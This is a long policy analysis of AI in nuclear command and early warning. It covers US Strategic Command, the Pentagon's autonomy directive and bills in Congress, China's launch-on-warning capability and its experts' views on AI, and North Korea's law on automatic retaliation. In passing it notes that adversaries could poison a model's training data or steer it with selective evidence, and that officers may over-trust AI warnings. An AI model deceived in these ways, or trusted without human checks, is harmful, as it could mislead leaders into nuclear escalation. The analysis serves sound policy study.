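Strategic Command's leaders have described AI as increasingly important to their work. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". In Senate testimony in March 2025, which Saalman quotes, he still spoke of "opportunities" to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and ML "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help the command analyse "vast data streams".

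Correll did not say which data streams he meant. A headquarters can use AI to sort intelligence reports or maintenance records without putting a trained model into the missile-warning system, so his statement does not show that the gap Cotton described has closed.

The best publicly documented uses of AI are only indirectly connected to the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman found that the national laboratories use OpenAI's models. She also found signs of AI in diagnostics for the terminals and radios that carry nuclear orders to the Air Force, and in maintenance and planning for the B-52 bomber, though it is often unclear from the documents whether a tool is in service or on trial. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, published a strategy for using AI in the design, manufacture, simulation and inspection of the stockpile.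 Mistakes in this work could be serious, but people would usually have weeks or months to find them.

The most important project under way would connect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to the military's general battle network, which the Pentagon calls Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the network's three functions as "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mostly in the second, to organise and analyse incoming information for commanders. Integrating NC3 is one of JADC2's five lines of effort, but it is hard to judge how far this has gone. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in the network and measure progress.

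Connecting conventional and nuclear command networks could affect nuclear decisions even if no AI were added to NC3 itself. Officers in nuclear command might receive a picture of the battlefield that software on the conventional network had already filtered. Kimball adds that an adversary's cyberattack on the conventional network could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal, and that misconfigured software meant mainly for conventional operations could cause an accident.

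Other programmes supply AI to the wider military. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced four pilot projects with advanced models, for uses ranging from command and decision support to software development. In June 2026 it said it would field a network of AI agents to help commanders with battle management and targeting. Neither announcement mentioned nuclear command, as far as the published accounts show, but such tools could reach it through the integration plan.

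AI that devises nuclear response options remains a proposal. According to Kimball, some advocates want software to offer commanders, and even the president, nuclear and non-nuclear options during an attack. In remarks reported by GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll said the department must incorporate AI for "decision and warfighting advantage." Nobody outside the government knows whether a trained model already helps judge missile warnings.

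### The case for AI in the warning and advice

Supporters of AI in nuclear command point to weaknesses in the present system, in which fixed rules and tired officers can miss a faint or unfamiliar signal. A president who learns of an attack late, or never, has lost control of the decision as surely as one who acts on a false alarm. Cotton argues that better analysis would also help deter an attack, because an enemy would have less hope of catching the United States unprepared.

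Software could also give the president more time to decide. If it halved the ten minutes that assessment and briefing might take during a 30-minute missile flight, the president would have about 14 minutes instead of nine. Officials could use the extra five minutes to call another government or wait for data from another radar.

The reply is that people may check less as the software gets better. Some invented numbers show how this could cancel the gain. An old system raises 100 false alarms over some period, and officers recognise 99 of them, so one reaches the president. A new model raises only 20. But officers have grown used to its being right and recognise only 18 of the 20, so two reach the president. The model is five times as accurate, and the danger has doubled. In general, the new system is safer only if

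false alarms it raises × share officers miss < the same product for the old system

In this example, officers would have to catch more than 19 of the 20 to make the whole system safer. Nobody has published such figures for real warning centres, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But the formula shows that testing the software alone cannot establish whether the whole system is safer.

Opaque models make the officers' task harder. Nazir and Imtiaz compare Petrov, who knew how his satellites worked and that they could fail, with an official who gets a 94 per cent probability of a launch from a deep-learning model and cannot reconstruct where the figure came from. John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries that AI which merges many sources into one picture "may create false confidence in the information". Kimball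 quotes this warning and adds that language models can invent facts and that an adversary can tamper with their training data.

Models have few real nuclear attacks and crises to learn from, and this is harder to fix than opacity. Engineers can train a model on simulated attacks, but it then learns what its designers expect an attack to look like. It may do well in tests written by the same designers and still fail on an event they never imagined, such as the sunlight on clouds that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm. More computing power would not solve this problem. A model could still be useful for narrower tasks with plenty of data, such as tracking an object after a sensor has found it.

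A different concern, raised by Kimball (2026) in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, is that algorithms will hand commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out more creative solutions. Staff officers already narrow the choices, since the president's satchel holds options that planners chose in advance. But planners have had months to debate those options, and a president can ask an adviser on the call why one is missing. If software produced the list a minute earlier, the adviser may not know.

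These objections are strongest when software is used to produce a single probability that an attack is real or a ranked list of responses to it. They are much weaker when it is used for maintenance, training or peacetime planning. They are also somewhat weaker when the software looks for reasons to doubt an alarm, for instance by checking whether exercise data has entered the live system. Nazir and Imtiaz favour a related design called "default-to-delay", in which strange inputs slow the process down. In a real attack, however, the delay would use up minutes needed by a president who wanted to launch before impact.

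Kimball would keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. The disconnection would stop a machine from launching by itself, but a president could still believe a false warning, so warnings also need an independent check.

### A looser standard for conventional weapons

For other weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the 2023 version, has said the drafters deliberately left out the word "loop" because it wrongly implies that someone supervises a weapon continuously from launch to impact.

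In 2023, an advisory board to the State Department urged the government to resist the phrase "human control" for a similar reason. Many precision-guided munitions steer themselves after a person has launched them, and the board saw no conflict between their use and the laws of war. But American officials readily use both "human control" and "in the loop" when they discuss nuclear weapons.

The word "appropriate" gives commanders a lot of discretion. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it has never had a clear definition. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement even on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

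Saalman notes that the two standards complicate matters for platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. The difficulty is greater when those platforms belong to the enemy. If an American drone swarm hunting Chinese launchers destroyed a nuclear-armed DF-26, Directive 3000.09 would apply, because the drones carry conventional explosives. The officer who sent them may have exercised "appropriate" judgment without approving each target. The nuclear rule would not apply, because the United States would have used no nuclear weapon. That rule covers an American president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but not a decision to launch a conventional strike that could lead China's leaders to use theirs.

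The Pentagon did not change the directive in 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider earlier restraints. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive itself and called for annual reviews afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether a new version has appeared.

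The memorandum keeps commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. The accompanying White House summary, *Fact Sheet* (2026), calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Both documents also push the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo set early deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

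Targeting doctrine has already moved further away from keeping a human in the loop. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions. A new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop rather than in it. The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

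A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official and the chapter can both be accurate, since the official described present systems and the chapter describes possible ones. But the chapter suggests that the Pentagon thinks conventional targeting may eventually stop requiring a human in the loop.

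### Limits from companies and from Congress

AI companies have tried to set their own limits. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon held that suppliers should allow any lawful use. Trump's June memorandum supports this position. Nguyen and Horowitz report in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use. A supplier's terms are therefore a weak safeguard for nuclear command, and the government's own rules matter more.

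Several members of Congress want to make those rules binding. In 2023 a bipartisan group proposed denying federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control". In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that aims, among other things, to ensure "that a human is on the switch to launch nuclear weapons", as quoted in CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*.

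Senator Mark Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act deals with autonomous weapons in general. His office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* presents it alongside a second bill, which would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the skills of its personnel. That study could be relevant to warning centres, because an officer who no longer practises reading raw sensor data is poorly prepared to overrule a machine.

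Much of Kelly's first bill is now in the Senate's draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, which the Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft mainly follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It would write the main standards of Directive 3000.09 into law, add "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and require that operators can supervise a system, interrupt it and see adequate data about what it is doing. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses.

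On nuclear weapons, the draft would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Section 1638 only states a policy, while the draft would impose a ban that expressly covers the decision. The ban's reach depends on how the word "for" is read. Under a broad reading, it would cover software that advises the president on a launch decision. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) takes the narrower view that the text essentially bans AI from launching the weapons. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on 2 June, and this omission also supports the narrower reading. Under that reading, AI could still assess warnings and rank responses.

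The House committee's version is less demanding. It requires the Pentagon to update its policy, taking many of the same issues into account, but leaves the details to the department.

By mid-November the two chambers had not agreed on a final act. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies total defence spending as the biggest dispute. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expects the act and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take control on 3 January 2027. If the present Congress does not finish the act, the next one will have to start with a new bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names Reed as next in line to lead the Senate committee.

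## China's early warning and faster retaliation

China has not published a rule like the American one requiring people to take part in informing and executing nuclear decisions. For most of its history as a nuclear power, it had less need of one because its leaders planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed, when they could confirm it without software. American reports now describe a force that could fire within minutes of a satellite warning. If they are right, the people who judge that warning will matter as much in China as in the United States.

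### Retaliation after an attack has landed

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and has pledged ever since not to use nuclear weapons first. Mao Zedong wanted the bomb as protection against "nuclear blackmail", and he and his successors thought a small arsenal would be enough. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) says Chinese doctrine held that a force able to survive a first strike made early warning unnecessary. China also kept its weapons on low alert, with the warheads stored apart from the missiles.

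A false alarm could do little harm under this arrangement, because officers who saw a warning could wait half an hour to see whether anything exploded. But an attacker might destroy most of a small force on the ground, and American missile defences might then stop much of what was left. As recently as 2020, the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile at only about 200 warheads.

### What the Pentagon describes

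In its annual report on China's military, published on 23 December 2025, the Pentagon assesses that China is making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which it considers similar to launch on warning. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) describes how the system would work. Infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the alert and add data about the missile's path. China's leaders could then order a counterstrike before the first warhead exploded.

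The missiles for such a counterstrike would probably come from three silo fields that outside researchers discovered in 2021. The fields can hold up to 320 missiles, whose solid fuel lets crews fire them quickly. In December 2024 Chinese forces launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could rapidly launch missiles from many silos.

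Even a four-minute alert would leave a Chinese leader little time to decide. If the missile's flight took 30 minutes and the other steps matched the illustrative American timings, the leader would have seven minutes, or none if the missile came from a nearby submarine. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, whom Cheng quotes, expects a Chinese leader to have only "a couple of minutes of deliberation".

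Some of the American claims are better supported than others. The table compares them with researchers' work and with China's statements.

| | American government | Researchers | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | "Low 600s" through 2024; over 1,000 by 2030 | 620 in 2026 | No figure; "the minimum level required for national security" |
| Missiles in the new silos | More than 100 | Not confirmed from satellite images | No acknowledgement |
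| Warning satellites | Infrared sensors that detect launches | At least three satellites | Telecommunications satellites |
| Launching before impact | Progress towards the capability | Basic elements in place, but policy apparently unchanged | Improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" |

The warhead estimates agree closely, but the claim about the silos is harder to check. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists monitors the three silo fields with commercial satellite images and has not found enough evidence to corroborate the claim. He acknowledges that the Pentagon may have relied on informants or intercepted signals.

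China also needs warheads on its silo missiles before it can retaliate with them. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) assigns 150 warheads to the new silos but assumes that China normally keeps most of its warheads in storage. It estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 were on missiles in January 2026, some of them perhaps on submarines. If that is correct, China could fire only a small part of its arsenal on warning unless it had already raised its alert level. Raising it would itself be close to a nuclear-use decision, and American satellites might detect the preparations.

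In April 2026 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, James Adams, told Congress that China's arsenal of intercontinental missiles had not grown in 2025 and stood at about 400. But he expected China to add around 400 warheads over the next five years and said that the readiness of its nuclear forces was rising. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported his testimony in *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*.

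China's November 2025 white paper mentions better early warning and faster response, but *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) points out that it does not confirm a plan to launch before incoming missiles land. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) concludes that China has the sensors, missiles on alert and command structures for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture, but does not appear to have adopted one yet. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting one. The disagreement is partly about intentions, which satellite images cannot settle, because a government that is able to launch on warning can still decide to wait when a warning comes.

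### Whether launching on warning breaks the pledge

Under a strict reading, a no-first-use pledge allows a country to use nuclear weapons only after suffering a nuclear attack. Launching on warning would break the pledge, because nothing has yet exploded. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an influential Chinese military textbook, allows a counterattack after "truly ascertaining" that the enemy has launched nuclear missiles. It treats the enemy's launch as first use, and therefore the counterattack as consistent with the pledge.

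Fu Cong, formerly the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, disagreed. Cheng reports that Fu called on all nuclear-armed states to abandon launch on warning, which he considered a violation of no first use. The 2025 white paper describes China's general defence policy as "striking only after being attacked" but does not define when an attack begins.

The military writers' reading works only if the warning is true. If China launched while American nuclear missiles really were on their way, few people would accuse it of using nuclear weapons first. If it launched on a false alarm, it would start a nuclear war while its leaders believed they were keeping their promise. Keeping the pledge would therefore depend on the accuracy of the sensors and the judgement of the people reading them.

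The textbook's condition is also hard to meet because it requires certainty that the incoming missiles are nuclear, which neither satellites nor radars can provide.

China could avoid the conflict by moving its launchers and preparing its forces after a warning but firing only after a nuclear explosion, though it would risk losing the missiles in its silos. The 2020 edition of the textbook omits the passage on early warning counterstrike but stresses high alert and rapid response. Cheng infers that China wants to be able to respond quickly without committing itself to launching before impact.

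### The Central Military Commission and the purges

The white paper describes command of the nuclear forces as "highly centralized under a streamlined and efficient process". According to the study that Saalman cites, orders would go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. The theatre commands, which run conventional campaigns, would not relay them. The study places the main command centre in Beijing, with other command posts underground, on vehicles or in aircraft.

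Until 2024, China's large early-warning radars belonged to a separate branch, the Strategic Support Force. Cheng thinks its dissolution probably gave the Central Military Commission more direct oversight of early warning. China has not published how the commission would reach a decision, whether Xi Jinping could make it alone, or who would take over if nobody could reach him.

Xi has removed many of the officers this system depends on. The Pentagon counts dozens of senior officials removed from the air force, the navy and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. It links corruption in procurement to faulty equipment, including malfunctioning silo lids, and considers short-term disruption to the forces very likely. Adams testified in 2026 that modernisation was moving quickly despite the purges.

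The removals in the Rocket Force could strengthen or weaken control over nuclear use. Cheng reads them as a sign that Xi doubts the force's reliability, and expects him to avoid delegating launch authority in advance. This would lower the risk that a commander fires without an order, but it would also make the outcome depend more on Xi and the advice that reaches him. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Cheng cites, describes an increasingly opaque circle around Xi that rewards loyalty. An officer who owes his position to a purge may hesitate to tell Xi that a warning from the country's expensive new satellites is probably false. He may also be afraid to report an alarm that later proves false. No published evidence shows which fear is stronger.

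Zhao (2025) argues in *China May Be Changing Its Nuclear Strategy* that launching on early warning would put Chinese leaders under more pressure and make them more likely to misinterpret a threat. Under the old practice, a leader whose advisers were timid or inexperienced at least had time to discover the truth.

### What Chinese experts expect from AI

Chinese researchers disagree about whether AI would make these decisions safer. Many of the optimists start from the problem that warning sensors produce more information than officers can absorb in a few minutes. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes proposals for AI to screen this information and separate false warnings from real ones, giving commanders more time. Nuclear rivals who distrust each other also have to guess at each other's intentions, and a 2018 Tsinghua University report,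 summarised by Saalman, argues that better reconnaissance would give them more credible information.

Other Chinese experts point to the shortage of training data and the risk of deception. An enemy who knew how a model weighed evidence could lead it to the wrong conclusion by showing it some things and hiding others. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) reports a further worry that, in a crisis, neither side can predict what the other's AI will recommend or why, because the models are opaque.

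China's technical research seems to lean towards the optimists. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, found several projects by researchers linked to the armed forces that use machine learning to combine data from many sensors into one verdict. Combining the data reduces noise and means the system can keep working if one sensor fails. But an officer who sees only that verdict may be unable to check whether the satellite and the radar each detected the missile independently. Richter and Tom therefore suspect that China has no firm requirement for confirmation by two separate kinds of sensor.

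Korda, by contrast, is inclined to think that China's satellites and radars, if the Pentagon describes them accurately, would work much like the American and Russian systems, which rely on two kinds of sensor. Both views could be correct, since a country can own two independent sensors and still use one program to merge their data. Richter and Tom acknowledge that published research cannot reveal China's secret launch procedures. They would be reassured by evidence that China assesses each sensor's data separately, or that officers treat the merged result only as advice.

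Richter and Tom also found signs that speed matters more than caution. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. A director at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. But a writer in the armed forces' newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to adopt it.

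Chinese experts worry that American AI might find the weapons China needs for retaliation. China moves many of its missiles on trucks so that an attacker cannot know where to aim. Software that combined satellite images, radar and intercepted signals could narrow the search. Yuan describes a fear that American forces could then destroy launchers and submarines with precise conventional or nuclear strikes, and that AI could also improve missile defences against any missiles China still managed to launch. One of his sources is an article co-written by Tianjiao Jiang, the Fudan scholar who proposed red lines for AI.

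The Tsinghua report describes how even imperfect tracking could lead to war by making China doubt that enough of its missiles would survive. China's leaders might then face what the report calls a dilemma between attacking too early and losing the war. They could try to escape it by deceiving or attacking American sensors, but the United States might see an attack on its sensors as the start of a larger attack.

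Sceptics in China reply that mountains, caves and distance still protect mobile launchers, and that small drones lack the range to reach the launchers and the explosive power to break a hardened silo. The Tsinghua paper itself suggests stronger silos as one remedy that would not require faster decisions.

These writings are better evidence of the ideas being discussed than of official plans. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports Zhao's view that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy.

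### How likely an alarm is to be real

The hope that AI will sort false warnings from real ones runs into the rarity of nuclear attacks, which makes most alarms false even with excellent sensors. If the sensors never miss an attack, then

share of alarms that are real = attacks per year ÷ (attacks per year + false alarms per year)

The true rates are unknown, but suppose for illustration that a real attack is expected once in 10,000 years and the sensors give one false alarm every ten years. Over 10,000 years there would be 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. Now suppose AI makes false alarms a hundred times rarer. There would still be ten for each real attack, so a leader who launched on an alarm would have only about a 9 per cent chance of responding to a real attack.

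If a crisis makes an attack a hundred times more likely than usual, a warning from the same sensors is much more likely to be real.

| | One false alarm in 10 years | One false alarm in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Calm: one attack expected in 10,000 years | 0.1% | 9% |
| Crisis: an attack is 100 times more likely | 9% | 91% |

With the better sensors, an alarm in a crisis is probably real. But a crisis can produce more false alarms, because more missiles and aircraft are moving and an enemy may be jamming or hacking the sensors. If false alarms became ten times more frequent, the probability that an alarm is real would fall from 91 per cent to 50 per cent.

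The two rows of the table differ in how likely an attack was judged to be before the alarm sounded. Sensors cannot supply that estimate, so somebody has to make it from diplomacy, troop movements and knowledge of the other government. A mistake in it is as serious as a faulty satellite. A leader who wrongly believes that Washington is about to strike will put the chance that the alarm is real at 91 per cent instead of 9 per cent, although the sensors have detected the same thing in both cases.

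People can also add evidence about the alarm itself. Stanislav Petrov doubted the 1983 warning partly because it showed only five missiles. Suppose that such a small number is 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. If an alarm had a 91 per cent chance of being real, or odds of ten to one, dividing by 50 would reduce the odds to one to five, or about 17 per cent. Engineers could write that rule into software, but a person has the advantage of being able to use evidence that no engineer thought to include, such as a phone call from the other capital or news of a rocket test nearby.

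Advance notice of missile tests would remove one source of false alarms. China has a notification agreement with Russia, and it informed several countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The Pentagon reports that Beijing shows no interest in discussing a similar agreement with the United States.

How certain a leader needs to be before firing depends on what could be lost by waiting. The Bulletin's table lists 221 warheads for missiles in silos, whose positions an attacker knows, and 260 for long-range missiles on trucks and submarines. If most of those 260 could survive, a leader who doubted an alarm could wait for the first explosion and still retaliate. American software that could locate the trucks and submarines would make waiting much less safe, even if it had no connection with any nuclear system, and would give China a reason to trust its warnings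 sooner.

### The DF-26 and the problem of two warheads

All these figures assume an alarm about nuclear missiles. In a war in the western Pacific, most missiles would probably carry conventional explosives, but the DF-26 shows how hard it would be to keep a conventional war from becoming nuclear. It travels by truck, has a range of about 4,000 kilometres and can reach the American base on Guam. Cheng calls it "hot-swappable", meaning its crews can quickly replace a conventional warhead with a nuclear one in the field.

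The Bulletin lists 300 launchers and assumes that roughly a third of them, or about 100, have a nuclear mission. In 2024 SIPRI assumed that half of a smaller force of about 216 launchers did, or about 108.

An American commander would have strong conventional reasons to destroy these launchers, which threaten ships and airfields. If a third are nuclear and the commander cannot tell which, the chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher is about 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, where n is the number destroyed. That is 33 per cent for one launcher and 87 per cent for five. The chance would be lower if China kept its nuclear launchers hidden far from the fighting, but a commander who sent drones to hunt for launchers could hardly rely on that.

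Chinese leaders would then have to judge whether the loss was part of the conventional fighting or the start of an attempt to disarm them. A 2004 Chinese military text lists conventional attacks on nuclear facilities among the situations that could justify "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence". Cheng interprets this as permission to make nuclear threats rather than to strike first, and other analysts suspect a bluff, but American planners cannot be sure that either interpretation is right.

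The United States would face the same uncertainty. If China fired a DF-26 at Guam, American satellites would detect the launch but not the type of warhead. The president would have to judge from the course of the war whether the missile was nuclear, and decide whether to wait and find out.

American and Chinese analysts also explain the ambiguity differently, according to research by David Logan that Cheng cites. American analysts tend to think China mixes the two forces on purpose, to make an enemy hesitate before attacking either, while Chinese analysts often do not see the mixing as deliberate. An American officer who believed it was deliberate might expect China to have planned for losing some nuclear launchers, and so underestimate the alarm in Beijing when it happened.

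## North Korea's law on automatic nuclear retaliation

In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically" from an attack on its command system. The law responds to the risk that, if only Kim Jong Un can order a nuclear strike, an enemy might disarm the country by killing him. South Korea plans to strike his leadership as well as his launchers if war comes, and a missile from Seoul could reach Pyongyang in minutes. These threats and a far smaller arsenal give Kim less reason to wait than a Chinese leader has. A Chinese leader who doubted a warning could wait for the first explosion, as long as enough missiles were likely to survive it.

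### The 2022 law and the 2026 constitution

North Korea's parliament passed the law unanimously on 8 September 2022, according to state media accounts cited in *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, a paper from IFANS, a South Korean diplomatic research institute. The state news agency KCNA presents the nuclear forces as defensive in its release, *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). But NK News' *Full text*, which compares the law with its 2013 predecessor, finds five situations in which North Korea might use nuclear weapons, including when it believes a nuclear or non-nuclear attack is imminent.

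Two provisions of the law deal with command. 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, quotes both in the official English translation in its analysis *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022). Under the first, the nuclear forces "shall obey the monolithic command" of the president of State Affairs, Kim, who has "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. Under the second, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately to destroy the hostile forces" if the command system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces". The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

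This condition is easy to meet. An attack only has to endanger the command system, even if it is not nuclear and does not kill Kim or cut him off from his forces. A cyberattack on a military network might qualify. The provision also leaves open who decides whether the condition has been met, which matters a great deal when communications are failing and nobody is sure why.

North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026. South Korea's government released the text in May, and North Korea put it online in November, as Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*. Article 89 now gives Kim explicit command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization", as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement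 the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). Kim appoints the members of that organisation.

The clause on automatic retaliation has the same wording as in 2022, although some news reports in May presented it as new. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, for example, attributes it to a "revised" article of the nuclear law. The new element of Article 89 is the permission to delegate, which the Institute for the Study of War considers North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. The article does not contain the word "automatically".

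38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article very probably just makes existing war plans public. It also says the 2022 law already provided for delegation, but 38 North's 2022 analysis found nothing in the law about passing launch authority to a successor. The texts now available support the earlier analysis. Even so, North Korea may well have had secret plans for delegation by 2022.

The constitution does not restrict delegation to retaliatory strikes. Park Won-gon of Ewha Womans University believes the change is meant to allow pre-emptive and rapid strikes, and that a nuclear response could go ahead automatically if Kim were unable to decide (quoted in Kwon, 2026, *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*).

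Two events shortly before the amendment showed how vulnerable a leader can be. American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January 2026, and on 28 February Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior military officials. Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, describes the amendment as a likely response. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, called Iran "the wake-up call". These events may explain why North Korea wrote delegation into its constitution in March, but the fear behind it is older. *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* reports that in 2022 Kim cited South Korea's plans for pre-emptive strikes as a sign that the situation was worsening.

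### What "automatically" could mean

"Automatic" retaliation could mean that Kim prepares orders in advance, that he gives other people the authority to launch, or that a machine launches without human involvement. People would have a different amount of control in each case.

38 North judged in 2022 that the law came closest to an arrangement in which Kim would record or write a launch order before he lost contact with his forces, perhaps when he feared an imminent attack. Officers would then fire the available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets. The law's phrase "operation plan decided in advance" fits this reading well. People would still be involved, because the law says the nuclear command organisation assists Kim "in the whole course from decision concerning nuclear weapons to execution". But 38 North thinks the surviving officials are meant to get the order to the launch units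 quickly, not to review the plan.

The arrangement suits a leader who distrusts his generals, and Kim has replaced his far more often than his father or grandfather did. In peacetime, he could keep warheads and missiles at separate sites under separate commanders so that nobody could launch without him. In a crisis, he would have to bring them together and send the order before an attack reached him. An order written days earlier cannot account for a ceasefire or a mistaken report, and it leaves nobody in charge of ending the war.

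On one reading of the law, the authority to launch would pass from Kim to other people. He could name a political successor or permit commanders to launch if they lost contact with him. Article 89 is the best evidence for this reading, since it names the body that could receive the authority. The growth of North Korea's short-range arsenal is further evidence. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) puts the total at 60 to 100 weapons and describes simulated strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. In February 2026 North Korea unveiled 50 new launchers for 600-millimetre rockets that can carry nuclear warheads. Robert Kelly of Pusan National University argues that these weapons might be unusable in a war that isolated Pyongyang, unless front-line commanders could fire them on their own authority. *Kim Jong Un Wants Tactical Nuclear Weapons 'Across Multiple Domains'*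 (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Kim called in late November for such weapons to serve in more roles.

The main objection to delegating launch authority is political. If Kim named a successor or trusted a general with nuclear weapons, he would be admitting that somebody else could make his most important decision, and he might create a rival. The constitution allows him to delegate, but nobody outside North Korea knows whether he has. *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control*, a study from the US National Defense University, suggests a compromise in which front-line units receive some authority over short-range weapons while long-range missiles stay under a prepared order from Kim.

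With a technical trigger, sensors or software would detect the attack and start the launch. There is little evidence for such a system. According to Cheon's paper for the Nautilus Institute, North Korea said in 2014 that it had automated its missile launch systems. But this could mean only that a computer aims and fires the missile after an officer gives the order. The Washington Times (2024) reports that North Korea specialists doubt that such a centralised and suspicious government would hand the decision to a machine.

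DW's *North Korea says missile launch was nuclear response drill* (2024) describes North Korea's "nuclear trigger" as a system for managing and controlling nuclear weapons, though the name can suggest a machine that retaliates automatically. State media said the country first tested the system on 22 April 2024, in an exercise that Kim supervised. The exercise began with a nuclear crisis alert called "Hwasan", or volcano, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Threatening the South with a 'Nuclear Trigger'*. The command system for a nuclear counterattack was then activated, and units launched 600-millimetre rockets with mock nuclear warheads. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Pledges Nuclear Buildup* says the system lets crews switch these launchers from conventional to nuclear rounds.

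All of this is compatible with people giving and carrying out every order. An earlier drill, in March 2023, practised the order for handling nuclear weapons and the procedures for different attack plans, according to state media reports cited by North Korea Leadership Watch. Another, in May 2025, simulated a nuclear counterstrike. Such drills make most sense if officers have a role in the process. They suggest that "trigger" refers to a fast chain of command, though state media choose what to reveal and could leave out an automatic component.

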